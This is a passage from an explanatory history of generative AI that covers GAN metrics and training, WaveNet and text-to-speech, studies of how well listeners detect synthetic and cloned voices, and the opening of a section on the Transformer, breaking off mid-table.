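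Even exact likelihoods would not have measured image quality reliably. Theis and colleagues consider a model that outputs noise 99% of the time and otherwise samples from an excellent model. Its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 (ln 100) below the excellent model's, a small gap given that different models of 32 × 32 colour images can differ by thousands. They concluded that looking at the samples is a reasonable test when the goal is to make images, and that researchers should generally avoid Parzen estimates. *Fast-converging Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Synthesis* (2018) still gives Parzen estimates for two datasets. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) cites a test in which annealed importance sampling, another way of estimating likelihood, was about 100 times as accurate as Parzen estimation.

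Two other scores took over, both based on Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score in 2016. For each generated image *x*, the classifier gives a probability *p*(*y*|*x*) for each label *y*, and averaging these over all the generated images gives *p*(*y*). The score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y))\right]\right)$$

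The Inception score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary across images. With ten labels, a generator that produces unmistakable images of all ten equally often scores 10, the maximum, while one that produces only unmistakable dogs scores 1. But the first generator would still score 10 if it produced only one picture per label, because the formula doesn't measure variety within a label. It also doesn't compare the generated images with real ones.

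Heusel and colleagues proposed Fréchet inception distance (FID) in 2017 to bring the real images in. The program runs both sets of images through Inception, records the values in a late layer, and summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance Σ:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 across the generated ones, the FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Too little variety in the generated images raises the FID through the second term. FID compares only means and covariances, so two sets of images can differ in other ways and still score zero.

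### Unstable training and mode collapse

Ordinary training lowers a single loss, but in a GAN each network's step changes the other's loss, so the two can undo each other's progress indefinitely. Goodfellow's tutorial illustrates this with the game *V* = *xy*, in which one player changes *x* to lower *V* and the other changes *y* to raise it. The equilibrium is at (0, 0), but with infinitely small steps the players circle it forever. If they take finite steps simultaneously, they spiral outward. From (1, 0), with steps of 0.1 times the slope, their distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step and reaches 1.64 after 100 steps.

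The most common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many random vectors to the same image or to a few similar ones. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the image with the highest *D*. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, the generator moves to another, and the cycle repeats. Complete collapse was rare, according to Goodfellow, but partial collapse, such as many views of the same dog, was common.

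For a while researchers thought the Jensen–Shannon divergence explained both why GANs cover few modes and why their images are sharp. Theis and colleagues showed that fitting a single bell curve to data with several peaks by minimising this divergence captures one peak and ignores the rest, whereas maximum likelihood spreads the curve over all of them. Goodfellow shared that view but dropped it after researchers found ways to train GANs on the KL divergence that maximum likelihood minimises, and the images were still sharp and covered few modes. This also weakens the usual explanation of blur in VAEs, because the direction of the KL divergence can't be the whole cause if a GAN with the same objective produces sharp images. Goodfellow's tutorial leaves the reason for the sharpness open.

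The fixes of the next few years came partly from trial and error. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) searched for architectures that trained reliably and arrived at DCGAN. It uses convolutional layers throughout, which learn how to change resolution, and applies batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch to mean 0 and variance 1. Without batch normalisation, deep generators collapsed all their samples to a single point. Applying it to every layer made training unstable, so DCGAN omits it from the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first.

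DCGAN generated 64 × 64 pixel images of bedrooms after training on about 3 million photographs. It also learned an orderly latent space. The average latent vector for three generated men with glasses, minus the average for men without glasses, plus the average for women without glasses, decoded to images of women with glasses. Goodfellow told Bauman that interest in GANs took off with this paper.

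Other fixes directly targeted mode collapse. Minibatch features let the discriminator compare each image with the rest of its batch, so it can easily reject a batch of near-duplicates. Unrolled GANs compute the generator's gradient through several future updates of the discriminator, so the generator gains less by switching to whatever image currently scores well.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changed the training objective to the earth mover's distance, the least total work needed to shift one distribution onto the other. The paper's example is a pair of parallel vertical lines a distance θ apart, one for the data and one for the generator. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is log 2 for every θ except zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the generator's line. The earth mover's distance is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as the lines get closer. The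 same problem can arise with images, because realistic ones fill only a thin part of the space of all pixel combinations, and early generated images may not overlap with them at all.

Nobody can compute this distance directly for images, but a duality theorem gives an equivalent form:

$$W=\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z}[f(G(z))]$$

The maximum is over functions *f* that change by at most one unit for each unit of distance between images. A network called the critic serves as *f*. It outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, and takes five training steps for each step of the generator. To limit how steep the critic could be, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01. They called this a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit, and a penalty on the critic's gradient soon replaced clipping.

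With a DCGAN generator, both the standard and Wasserstein objectives produced good 64 × 64 images of bedrooms. When Arjovsky and colleagues removed batch normalisation and kept the number of filters constant, the standard GAN failed to learn, but the Wasserstein GAN still worked. They saw no mode collapse in any experiment with the Wasserstein GAN. Its critic's loss also fell as the images improved, so researchers could follow training without inspecting samples. Training could still become unstable with momentum-based optimisers or high learning rates.

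*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) gives a rough measure of how much these methods helped. In a test with 1,000 possible combinations of three digits and a deliberately tiny discriminator, the original GAN objective covered 31 combinations on average, an unrolled GAN 372, and a Wasserstein GAN with the gradient penalty 640. The paper's own normalisation, plus a simplified form of minibatch features, raised this to 881. With full-sized networks, modern GANs easily covered all 1,000, so the test is a better guide to the methods' relative robustness than to how much of a problem collapse still was in practice.

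### Larger and more varied images

Karras and colleagues at Nvidia started both networks at 4 × 4 pixels and added layers during training until they reached 1024 × 1024. They faded in each new layer to avoid disturbing the ones already trained. The early stages set the general layout of a face, and the later ones only had to add detail. At full resolution, this was about 5.4 times as fast as training all the layers from the start. The final run took four days on eight graphics processors.

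No public dataset in common use had faces at that resolution, so they made one. They took 202,599 celebrity photographs, cleaned and enlarged them with neural networks, aligned them by the eyes and mouth, and kept the best 30,000. One of the cleaning networks was trained adversarially, so some of the fine detail in the "real" images was synthetic. On CIFAR-10, their best run raised the record Inception Score for models trained without labels from 7.90 to 8.80. The average over ten runs was 8.56, which they considered more meaningful.

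Faces are an easy subject in one respect, since they all have the same layout. ImageNet, with 1,000 object categories, was much harder. In late 2016, Goodfellow's tutorial showed 128 × 128 ImageNet samples. Few were recognisable, and some showed animals with the wrong number of body parts. Two years later, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) raised the Inception Score at that resolution from 52.5 to 166.5, compared with 233 for real images, and cut FID from 18.65 to 7.4.

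Their model, BigGAN, achieved its results largely through size. Using eight times as many images per batch raised the Inception Score by 46%, and widening every layer by half added another 21%. Brock and colleagues also introduced a truncation trick. After training, they redrew any latent value beyond a chosen threshold, which kept samples near the centre of the latent space, where images are more typical. This improves individual images but makes the set less varied. Their best results came from this kind of sampling. It raises the Inception Score, which doesn't measure variety within a category, so the jump to 166.5 overstates how much of ImageNet the model had captured. FID, which gets worse when variety is lost, also improved.

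BigGAN was still unstable to train. Its training runs eventually collapsed, and Brock and colleagues reported scores from weights saved just before the collapse. A strong penalty on the discriminator's gradient prevented collapse but reduced the Inception Score by 45%. They also found that the discriminator had memorised its training images, because it classified more than 98% of them correctly but did no better than chance on real images outside the training set.

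In December 2018, Karras, Laine and Aila at Nvidia published StyleGAN, which redesigned the generator. A small network converts the random vector into a second vector, which sets the scale and offset of the features at every resolution. Coarse layers control pose and face shape, while fine layers control colouring, so a user can combine the pose of one generated face with the colouring of another. Separate noise inputs supply small details such as the placement of hairs. On a new collection of 70,000 faces from Flickr, StyleGAN reached an FID of 4.40, compared with 8.04 for a Progressive GAN. In 2019, the website *This Person Does Not Exist* used StyleGAN to show visitors generated faces.

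| Model | Date | Training images | Resolution | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | June 2014 | Toronto Face Database | 48 × 48, greyscale | Parzen estimate 2057 |
| DCGAN | November 2015 | Bedrooms | 64 × 64 | None for image quality |
| Wasserstein GAN | January 2017 | Bedrooms | 64 × 64 | None for image quality |
| Progressive GAN | October 2017 | 30,000 celebrity faces | 1024 × 1024 | FID 7.30 |
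| BigGAN | September 2018 | ImageNet | 128 × 128 | FID 7.4 |
| | | | 256 × 256 | FID 8.1 |
| | | | 512 × 512 | FID 11.5 |
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | 70,000 Flickr faces | 1024 × 1024 | FID 4.40 |

FID values for different datasets are not comparable, so the similarity between BigGAN's 7.4 on a thousand kinds of object and Progressive GAN's 7.30 on aligned faces does not mean that the two models performed equally well.

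### The row of faces

Most people who encountered this progress saw it in a row of generated faces. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues on how criminals and states might misuse AI, printed four, one for each year. They came from the original GAN paper (2014), DCGAN (2015), a paper by Liu and Tuzel (2016) and Progressive GAN (2017). The first face is small, grey and blurred, with recognisable features, while the last could pass for a magazine photograph. Brundage and colleagues used the row as evidence that AI capabilities were improving quickly, and called the progress in image generation even more striking than that in image recognition. In January 2019 Goodfellow posted a version on Twitter with a StyleGAN face at the end, describing it as "4.5 years of GAN progress".

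The row of faces shows a real improvement, but it combines several changes. A 1024 × 1024 colour image contains about 1,365 times as many numbers as a 48 × 48 grey one, and part of that increase came from the new dataset. Nobody had tried to generate faces at high resolution in 2014, so the first picture reflects the small test sets of the time as well as the limits of the method. Each face is a single example, which can't show mode collapse, and faces were the subject that suited GANs best. Karras and colleagues wrote in the Progressive GAN paper that there was "a long way to true photorealism", although they thought convincing realism might be within reach for celebrity faces.

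ImageNet is a fairer test of pace because the dataset stayed the same while the models changed. Progress there was also fast, with BigGAN more than halving the best FID, but it came later. GANs took about another year to generate arbitrary subjects as well as they had generated the 2017 face, and longer for scenes with several interacting objects.

### Early deepfakes

The report on malicious use appeared just as the word "deepfake" was coming into use. In late 2017 a Reddit user with that name posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with celebrities' faces, and the news site Motherboard reported on them that December. The software that spread from those first posts used plain autoencoders, although later accounts often describe deepfakes as a product of GANs.

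The program trained one encoder and two decoders. The encoder compressed distorted pictures of person A and person B, and each decoder learned to reconstruct one person's undistorted face. Because the decoders shared the encoder, its output came to represent what the two sets of pictures had in common, such as pose, expression and lighting. To make a fake, the program encoded a frame showing A and passed the result to B's decoder, which produced B's face with A's expression. The loss was a pixel-by-pixel difference. The program had no discriminator, and it was not a VAE because it had no KL term or random sampling.

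A variant called faceswap-GAN soon added a discriminator to sharpen the results, and many later face-swapping programs did the same. But the first deepfakes relied on a consumer graphics card, an older technique and many pictures of famous people, whereas the faces in the row did not depict real people.

### From image generator to training signal

GANs lost their lead in general image generation in 2021. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol of OpenAI reported an FID of 4.59 on ImageNet at 256 × 256, against 6.95 for a deeper version of BigGAN. Training a diffusion model is an ordinary problem with one network and one loss. Goodfellow now says the objection raised at the farewell party was fair. He told Bauman that GANs are no longer the state of the art in large part because it is difficult to train a network inside another's training loop. GANs also played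 only a small part in systems that generate images from written prompts.

Their reputation as a methodological milestone has lasted better. In 2024 the NeurIPS conference gave a Test of Time award to the 2014 paper, which by then had more than 85,000 citations. Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, explain that the conference made an exception that year by honouring two papers. The other was on sequence-to-sequence learning, a forerunner of the Transformer.

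Some researchers think GANs lost partly because nobody had modernised them. In January 2025, *The GAN Is Dead; Long Live the GAN!*, by Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, introduced R3GAN. Its training objective scores each generated image relative to a real one, which discourages mode collapse, and penalises steep discriminator gradients on both kinds of image. The researchers proved that training with this objective converges when it starts near the equilibrium, a guarantee the original GAN objective lacks. This let them drop most of StyleGAN's accumulated tricks and use a simpler, more modern network. On Flickr faces at 256 × 256, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. These results are good evidence for the objective, but the experiments did not test higher resolutions or text prompts, so it remains unclear whether it could compete with large text-to-image systems.

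The discriminator has been more durable than the GAN as a whole. Goodfellow told Bauman in November 2025 that adversarial training was still a component of many image-generation systems. It is used to train the autoencoders in latent diffusion models and to speed up diffusion models, which tend to produce blurred images when their many steps are cut to one or two. For SDXL Turbo, released in 2023, Sauer and colleagues at Stability AI retrained a diffusion model to work in one to four steps. They used two losses, one that compares the model's output with that of the original slow model and one from a discriminator that compares it with real images.

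## WaveNet and generated speech

WaveNet is a neural network that generates sound as a raw waveform, one sample at a time. A sample is a single measurement of the sound wave's height, and WaveNet produced 16,000 of them for each second of speech. DeepMind presented it in September 2016 and tested it mainly on text-to-speech, the task of reading text aloud. WaveNet can calculate the exact likelihood of a recording, whereas a VAE can only calculate a bound on it and a GAN can't calculate it at all. Because WaveNet has to generate samples in order, it was at first too slow for any product.

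### Speech synthesis before September 2016

Most text-to-speech systems were concatenative. A voice actor recorded many hours of speech, engineers cut the recordings into short fragments, and a program joined suitable fragments to form each sentence. The joins could sound unnatural. A new emotion or intonation required a new set of recordings, as van den Oord and Walters (2017) explain in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant*.

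The alternative was parametric synthesis, in which a statistical model predicted a small set of numbers about every 5 milliseconds. These described the pitch of the voice, the resonances of the vocal tract and how noisy the sound was. A signal-processing program called a vocoder turned the numbers into a waveform. Parametric voices were easier to modify but often sounded muffled.

*WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) partly blames two assumptions built into these methods, neither of which its own model makes. A typical system analysed speech in windows of 20 to 30 milliseconds and assumed that the sound did not change within each one, although some consonants last less than 20 milliseconds. It also assumed that each sample depended linearly on earlier ones.

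### From pixels to sound

WaveNet's approach came from image generation. An autoregressive model generates a sequence one element at a time, with each element conditioned on those before it. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, January 2016) applied this to images by scanning them row by row. For each colour value, the network output one of 256 brightness levels.

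Their faster model, PixelCNN, used masked convolutions, which are ordinary image filters with some weights fixed at zero so that a prediction can't depend on pixels further along in the scan. On CIFAR-10 it needed 3.14 bits per dimension, compared with 3.00 for a slower recurrent version and 3.47 for the best earlier model. In June, van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) reduced PixelCNN's figure to 3.03 by changing its units, and added a way to specify what the image should show, in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*. WaveNet adopted both changes. Later autoregressive image models combined PixelCNN's convolutions with attention, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026).

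### How WaveNet predicts the next sample

WaveNet writes the probability of a whole waveform as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each sample:

$$p(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

This is an exact identity from probability theory, but the network only approximates it because it can use only a limited stretch of the preceding audio.

WaveNet's layers are causal convolutions, which combine each sample's features with earlier ones and never with later ones. If each filter covers two neighbouring positions, every layer extends the network's view by just one sample. Seeing 1,024 samples would take 1,023 layers. WaveNet therefore uses dilated convolutions, whose filters skip over positions. The first layer combines positions 1 apart, the next 2 apart, then 4, and so on up to 512. Ten layers then see

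$$1+(1+2+4+\cdots+512)=1{,}024$$

samples, or 64 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second. The pattern then starts again at 1. Three such blocks see 3,070 samples, about 192 milliseconds. The receptive field, as this span is called, was 240 milliseconds in the text-to-speech models.

Digital audio usually stores each sample as one of 65,536 values, too many for the network to choose among at every step. Van den Oord and colleagues reduced these to 256 with mu-law coding, an old telephone standard. For a sample *x* between −1 and 1, it computes

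$$f(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1+255|x|)}{\ln 256}$$

and then rounds the result to one of 256 evenly spaced levels. The logarithm stretches out quiet values, where a small error is easier to hear, and squeezes loud ones together. The table shows how many of the 128 positive levels lie below a given height.

| Height of the wave | After mu-law | Levels below it, evenly spaced | Levels below it, mu-law |
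|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 1 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 13 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 64 | 112 |
| 1 | 1 | 128 | 128 |

WaveNet uses gated units instead of rectified linear units. Each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs. It passes the first through tanh, which gives a value between −1 and 1, and the second through a sigmoid, which gives a value between 0 and 1. The unit outputs the product of these two values, so the second sum controls how much of the tanh value gets through. If the first sum is 1, tanh gives 0.76. A second sum of 2 lets through 88% of that, for an output of 0.67, while a second sum of −2 lets through 12%, for an output of 0.09.

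WaveNet controls the words and the voice by adding terms to both sums. The terms for the speaker's identity stay the same throughout, while those for the text change over time. A conventional language-processing program first converts the text into features such as the current phoneme (speech sound), the stress on the syllable and the syllable's position in the phrase. This sequence of features has fewer steps per second than the audio, so WaveNet stretches it to match.

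To generate speech, the program picks one of the 256 levels at random, weighted by their predicted probabilities, then feeds it back in as the newest sample and repeats.

### The listening tests

Van den Oord and colleagues trained WaveNet on 24.6 hours of US English and 34.8 hours of Mandarin, each from one professional speaker. Google already used these recordings for its own voices. The researchers also trained a concatenative and a parametric system on them. Paid native speakers then heard clips of 100 sentences that were not in the training data, one at a time and without knowing which system had produced each clip. Eight listeners rated the naturalness of each clip from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The researchers discarded about 40% of the ratings because the listeners had not worn headphones. The average rating is the mean opinion score, or MOS.

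| Speech | US English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Concatenative | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Natural speech, 256 levels | 4.46 | 4.25 |
| Natural speech, 65,536 levels | 4.55 | 4.21 |

The main reported result was that WaveNet cut the gap in ratings between synthetic and natural speech by more than half. In English, the best earlier system scored 0.69 below natural speech (3.86 against 4.55) and WaveNet scored 0.34 below, a reduction of 51%. In Mandarin the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.13, or 69%. These percentages are imprecise. Mandarin recordings scored 0.04 higher after mu-law coding had removed information from them, which can only be noise in the ratings, and the remaining gap of 0.13 is not much larger than that difference or the margins of error of 0.07 to 0.09. With the coded recordings as the reference, the reductions would be 58% in English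 and 63% in Mandarin.

Listeners weren't asked to tell synthetic voices from real ones, so a mean opinion score also can't show whether they could. It doesn't measure how a voice holds up over a long passage, and an average can hide occasional bad errors. WaveNet's advantage looked more modest in direct comparisons in Mandarin, where listeners preferred it to the parametric system in 29% of pairs, preferred the parametric system in 12.5%, and had no preference in the other 58%. In English, they preferred WaveNet to the concatenative system by 49% to 20%.

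### Babble, misplaced stress and drifting music

When van den Oord and colleagues trained WaveNet on 109 speakers without any text, it produced fluent babble, which van den Oord and Dieleman (2016) describe in the announcement as a mix of real and invented words. The network also reproduced breathing, mouth noises and the acoustics of the recording room. Its receptive field of about 300 milliseconds covered only the last two or three phonemes, too little context to produce coherent sentences.

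The same short memory caused errors in text-to-speech. Given only the features of the text, WaveNet sometimes stressed the wrong word, because the rise and fall of pitch across a sentence lasts much longer than 240 milliseconds. A separate model that predicted pitch just 200 times a second fixed this, and the scores in the table come from the version that used it. Another model supplied the duration of each phoneme, so WaveNet replaced the vocoder but still relied on other models for pitch and timing.

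Music was harder to generate than speech. The researchers trained WaveNet on about 200 hours of tagged clips and 60 hours of piano, and extended its receptive field to several seconds. The results were often pleasant, but genre, instruments and volume changed from one second to the next.

### Parallel WaveNet

Training WaveNet was fast because the full recording was already available, so the network could predict every sample from the real earlier ones in a single parallel pass. When generating speech, the network had to produce each sample before it could compute the next. At 24,000 samples a second, the rate Google wanted for its products, one second of speech took 24,000 passes in a row.

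In *Parallel WaveNet*, van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017) measured the original WaveNet at 172 samples a second on an Nvidia P100 graphics processor, or about 140 seconds of computing for each second of speech. Their replacement generated over 500,000 samples a second, which cuts the time to about 50 milliseconds. Google DeepMind's later retrospective, *WaveNet*, says the early versions took hours to generate each second of audio. That is inconsistent with its own figure of a 1,000-fold speed-up to 50 milliseconds, which implies a starting point of 50 seconds.

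The new network starts with a random number *z* for every sample and computes

$$x_t=z_t\cdot s(z_{<t})+\mu(z_{<t})$$

Here *s* and μ are outputs of a WaveNet-like network that takes the earlier random numbers as input instead of the earlier sound. All the random numbers exist at the start, so the program can compute every *x* at once. But it now has to calculate the likelihood of a real recording one sample at a time, which makes ordinary maximum-likelihood training impractical.

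Van den Oord and colleagues got around this by training the fast network, the student, against a finished WaveNet, the teacher. The student generates a clip in parallel, and the teacher scores all its samples in parallel, since the whole clip already exists. Each network only does what it does quickly. The loss is the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's:

$$D_{KL}(P_S\,\|\,P_T)=H(P_S,P_T)-H(P_S)$$

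The first term is low when the teacher assigns the student's clips high probability. The second, the entropy, rewards the student for producing varied clips. Without it, the student would produce only the single most probable waveform, which is close to silence. In white noise, for example, the most probable value of every sample is zero, so the most probable clip is silent.

Even with both terms, the student model needed additional losses. One matched the average energy at each frequency to that of real speech. Without it, the model produced whispered speech, according to van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin (2017) in *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet*. Another loss penalised bad pronunciation, and a third reduced noise.

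The student and teacher models both had a mean opinion score of 4.41, compared with 4.19 for a concatenative system. *Parallel WaveNet* attributes the increase from the original WaveNet's 4.21 to finer audio, with more samples per second and 65,536 amplitude levels instead of 256, but the training data had also grown from 25 to 65 hours. The researchers found that variants of the student scored too close together to distinguish, so they used paired comparisons instead.

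On 4 October 2017, Google began using the fast version of WaveNet for the US English and Japanese voices of its Assistant. In tests that van den Oord and Walters published that day, the main English voice scored 4.347, compared with 4.186 for the best system without WaveNet and 4.667 for human speech. WaveNet thus narrowed the gap between the older technology and human speech by about a third, compared with 51% the year before, partly because the older technology had improved. The gain was larger for a voice with only nine hours of recordings, whose score rose from 3.418 to 3.966.

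### Tacotron 2

WaveNet still needed hand-built language processing and separate models for pitch and duration. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues at Google, December 2017) replaced all of these with one network. The system, Tacotron 2, predicts a mel spectrogram from the letters of a sentence. This is a chart of the energy in 80 frequency bands every 12.5 milliseconds, with the bands spaced to suit human hearing. A modified WaveNet then turns the chart into sound. Because the spectrogram already contains the slow patterns of speech, a 12-layer WaveNet with 10.5 milliseconds of context was enough for high-quality audio.

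Tacotron 2 scored 4.53, compared with 4.58 for the speaker's own recordings and 4.34 for a WaveNet that used the older text features. The margins of error for Tacotron 2 and the recordings overlap, but when Shen and colleagues played the two side by side, listeners showed a small, statistically significant preference for the real speech, mostly because Tacotron 2 occasionally mispronounced words. The test sentences also shared phrases with the training data. On 37 news headlines, Tacotron 2's score fell to 4.15, about the same as the 4.14 for the WaveNet with the older features. In another set of 100 sentences, the researchers counted six with mispronunciations and 23 with unnatural rhythm, stress or pitch.

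### From waveforms to audio codes

Speech systems soon stopped generating waveforms one sample at a time. In *Probability Density Distillation with Generative Adversarial Networks for High-Quality Parallel Waveform Generation* (2019), Yamamoto, Song and Kim added a GAN discriminator to the training of a parallel student model. The student outperformed its autoregressive teacher in their tests.

Autoregression returned at a coarser level. A neural audio codec compresses each short stretch of sound into a few codebook entries, much as VQ-VAE does with images. A language model then predicts these codes in order, from the text and the preceding codes, and the codec's decoder converts them to sound. A sentence takes far fewer steps this way, so the model's context can cover the long-range structure that WaveNet couldn't reach. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, credit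 these codec language models with making it practical to imitate a voice from a short recording. Some current systems work differently, such as the open model F5-TTS, which uses a relative of diffusion.

Baroudi and colleagues tested Qwen3-TTS, a recent open system with 1.7 billion parameters. In its default mode, it takes a recording and its transcript and continues in the same voice, which makes it sensitive to mistakes in the transcript. When the researchers replaced one word with a wrong one, the estimated share of outputs with repeated, skipped or invented words rose from 1.1% to 14.4%. For three-word transcripts, it was 65%.

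### Telling synthetic voices from real ones

In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) tested whether listeners could tell generated speech from human speech, which a mean opinion score does not measure. They had 135 native speakers of US English label single clips as human or machine. With expressive voices from professional actors, listeners labelled real recordings human 70.7% of the time, with no detectable difference from two commercial systems, PlayHT (71.5%) and ElevenLabs (69.9%). The best open system reached 50.3%. Another open system, XTTS, received a higher quality rating than the real recordings but passed as human only 41.8% of the time, so high ratings are poor evidence that a voice is indistinguishable from a person's. These listeners were also easier to convince than the expert listener that a 2016 survey of AI researchers specified in its question about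 reading text aloud.

Voice clones of particular people do about as well. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made ElevenLabs clones from about four minutes of speech per person. Listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human; in a second experiment, the figures were 70% and 72%. Synthetic voices that did not copy a real person were easier to spot, with 41% and 39% labelled human in the two experiments. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from every clip, which took away some cues that might have identified the real voices.

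*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used less heavily edited recordings of 220 people. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of clones and 67.4% of real voices, only modestly better than guessing, and did better on longer clips. In a separate test, they judged a clone and its source to be the same person about 80% of the time. But listeners in *VIPBench* (2026) judged 41% of such pairs to be different people, which suggests that a clone can sound human and still not sound like the person it copies.

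Background sound and direct comparison make synthetic speech easier to detect. Baroudi and colleagues played a real clip from a meeting alongside a synthetic version of the same words, and listeners mistook the best Qwen3-TTS clones for the real recordings in 35.6% of rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. The test had only three listeners, who noticed that the clones lacked background voices and kept an unnaturally steady pace.

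Conversation remains harder to imitate than reading aloud. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine spoken-dialogue systems and collected 2,968 judgments by September 2025. Listeners judged the systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The systems followed the conversation almost as well as people did, but their rhythm and intonation were too regular, and they rarely hesitated or said "um". Scripted dialogues read by text-to-speech programs fooled listeners more often than most of the nine systems, so voice quality was only part of the problem.

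## The Transformer and the first pretrained language models

The Transformer is a neural network design for text and other sequences. It processes all the words of an input at once and combines them through attention, which builds a new representation of each word as a weighted average over the others. Eight researchers working at Google published it in June 2017 as a translation system. In 2018, OpenAI and then Google used the design for pretraining, in which a network learns a broad task from plentiful text before engineers adapt it to a particular one. OpenAI's model was GPT, the first of the series that later powered ChatGPT, and Google's was BERT.

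### Translation with recurrent networks

Before the Transformer, most neural networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network reads words in order and keeps a hidden state, a vector of numbers that it updates at every word:

$$h_t=f(x_t,h_{t-1})$$

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the current word and *h*<sub>t−1</sub> is the state after the previous one. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes a translator built from two such networks. The first, the encoder, read an English sentence and compressed it into 8,000 numbers. The second, the decoder, started from those numbers and produced the French translation one word at a time. Both networks used long short-term memory (LSTM) units, whose gates help preserve information over many steps.

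Translation researchers usually score systems with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. A good translation with different wording can therefore score poorly. On English to French, a combination of five LSTM translators scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a conventional system that pieced together translated phrases. The best system of the time scored 37.0. Reversing the order of the words in the English sentence raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues thought this helped because it put the first English words close to the first French ones, so the network had to retain information about those words for fewer steps.

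Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, identified the fixed-size vector as a bottleneck. They kept the encoder's state *h*<sub>j</sub> at every source word and gave the decoder a new weighted average of those states for each word it produced:

$$c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

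A small network computes the score *s*<sub>ij</sub>, which measures how relevant source word *j* is to output word *i*. The second formula, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the model.

Attention helped most with long sentences. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network without attention translated the first half correctly, then ended with a phrase meaning "depending on his state of health". With the same training data, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. Longer training raised it to 28.5, still behind the phrase-based system's 33.3, mainly because the network had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words. On sentences without unknown words, the network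 with attention scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported that attention added 5.0 points in translation between English and German.

These translators were still slow to train. Unlike WaveNet, a recurrent network can't process every position of a training example in parallel, because it must compute the state at word 49 before the state at word 50. Graphics processors are fast only when they have many calculations to do at once. Engineers can process many sentences side by side, but memory limits how many long ones fit. Sutskever and colleagues spread their network over eight processors, but its speed rose less than fourfold, from 1,700 to 6,300 words a second, and training took about ten days.

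### Queries, keys and values

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which uses attention without recurrence. Other researchers had already replaced recurrent networks with convolutional ones, which train in parallel, but these need more steps to connect words that are further apart, while a Transformer connects any two words in one step.

*Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's announcement of the design, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The meaning of "bank" depends on "river", four words later. A recurrent network reading from left to right has to process every word in between, while a Transformer can give "river" a large weight when it computes the new representation of "bank".

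Each word, or piece of a word, is a token, and each token starts as a vector of 512 numbers. Learned weights turn that vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", the network compares its query with the key of every token in the sentence, and the resulting scores determine how much of each token's value goes into the average. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked as rows of the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole operation is

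$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where *d*<sub>k</sub> is the length of each query and key. This is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very efficiently.

In a tiny example with *d*<sub>k</sub> = 4, the query for "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and there are only two tokens to attend to:

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
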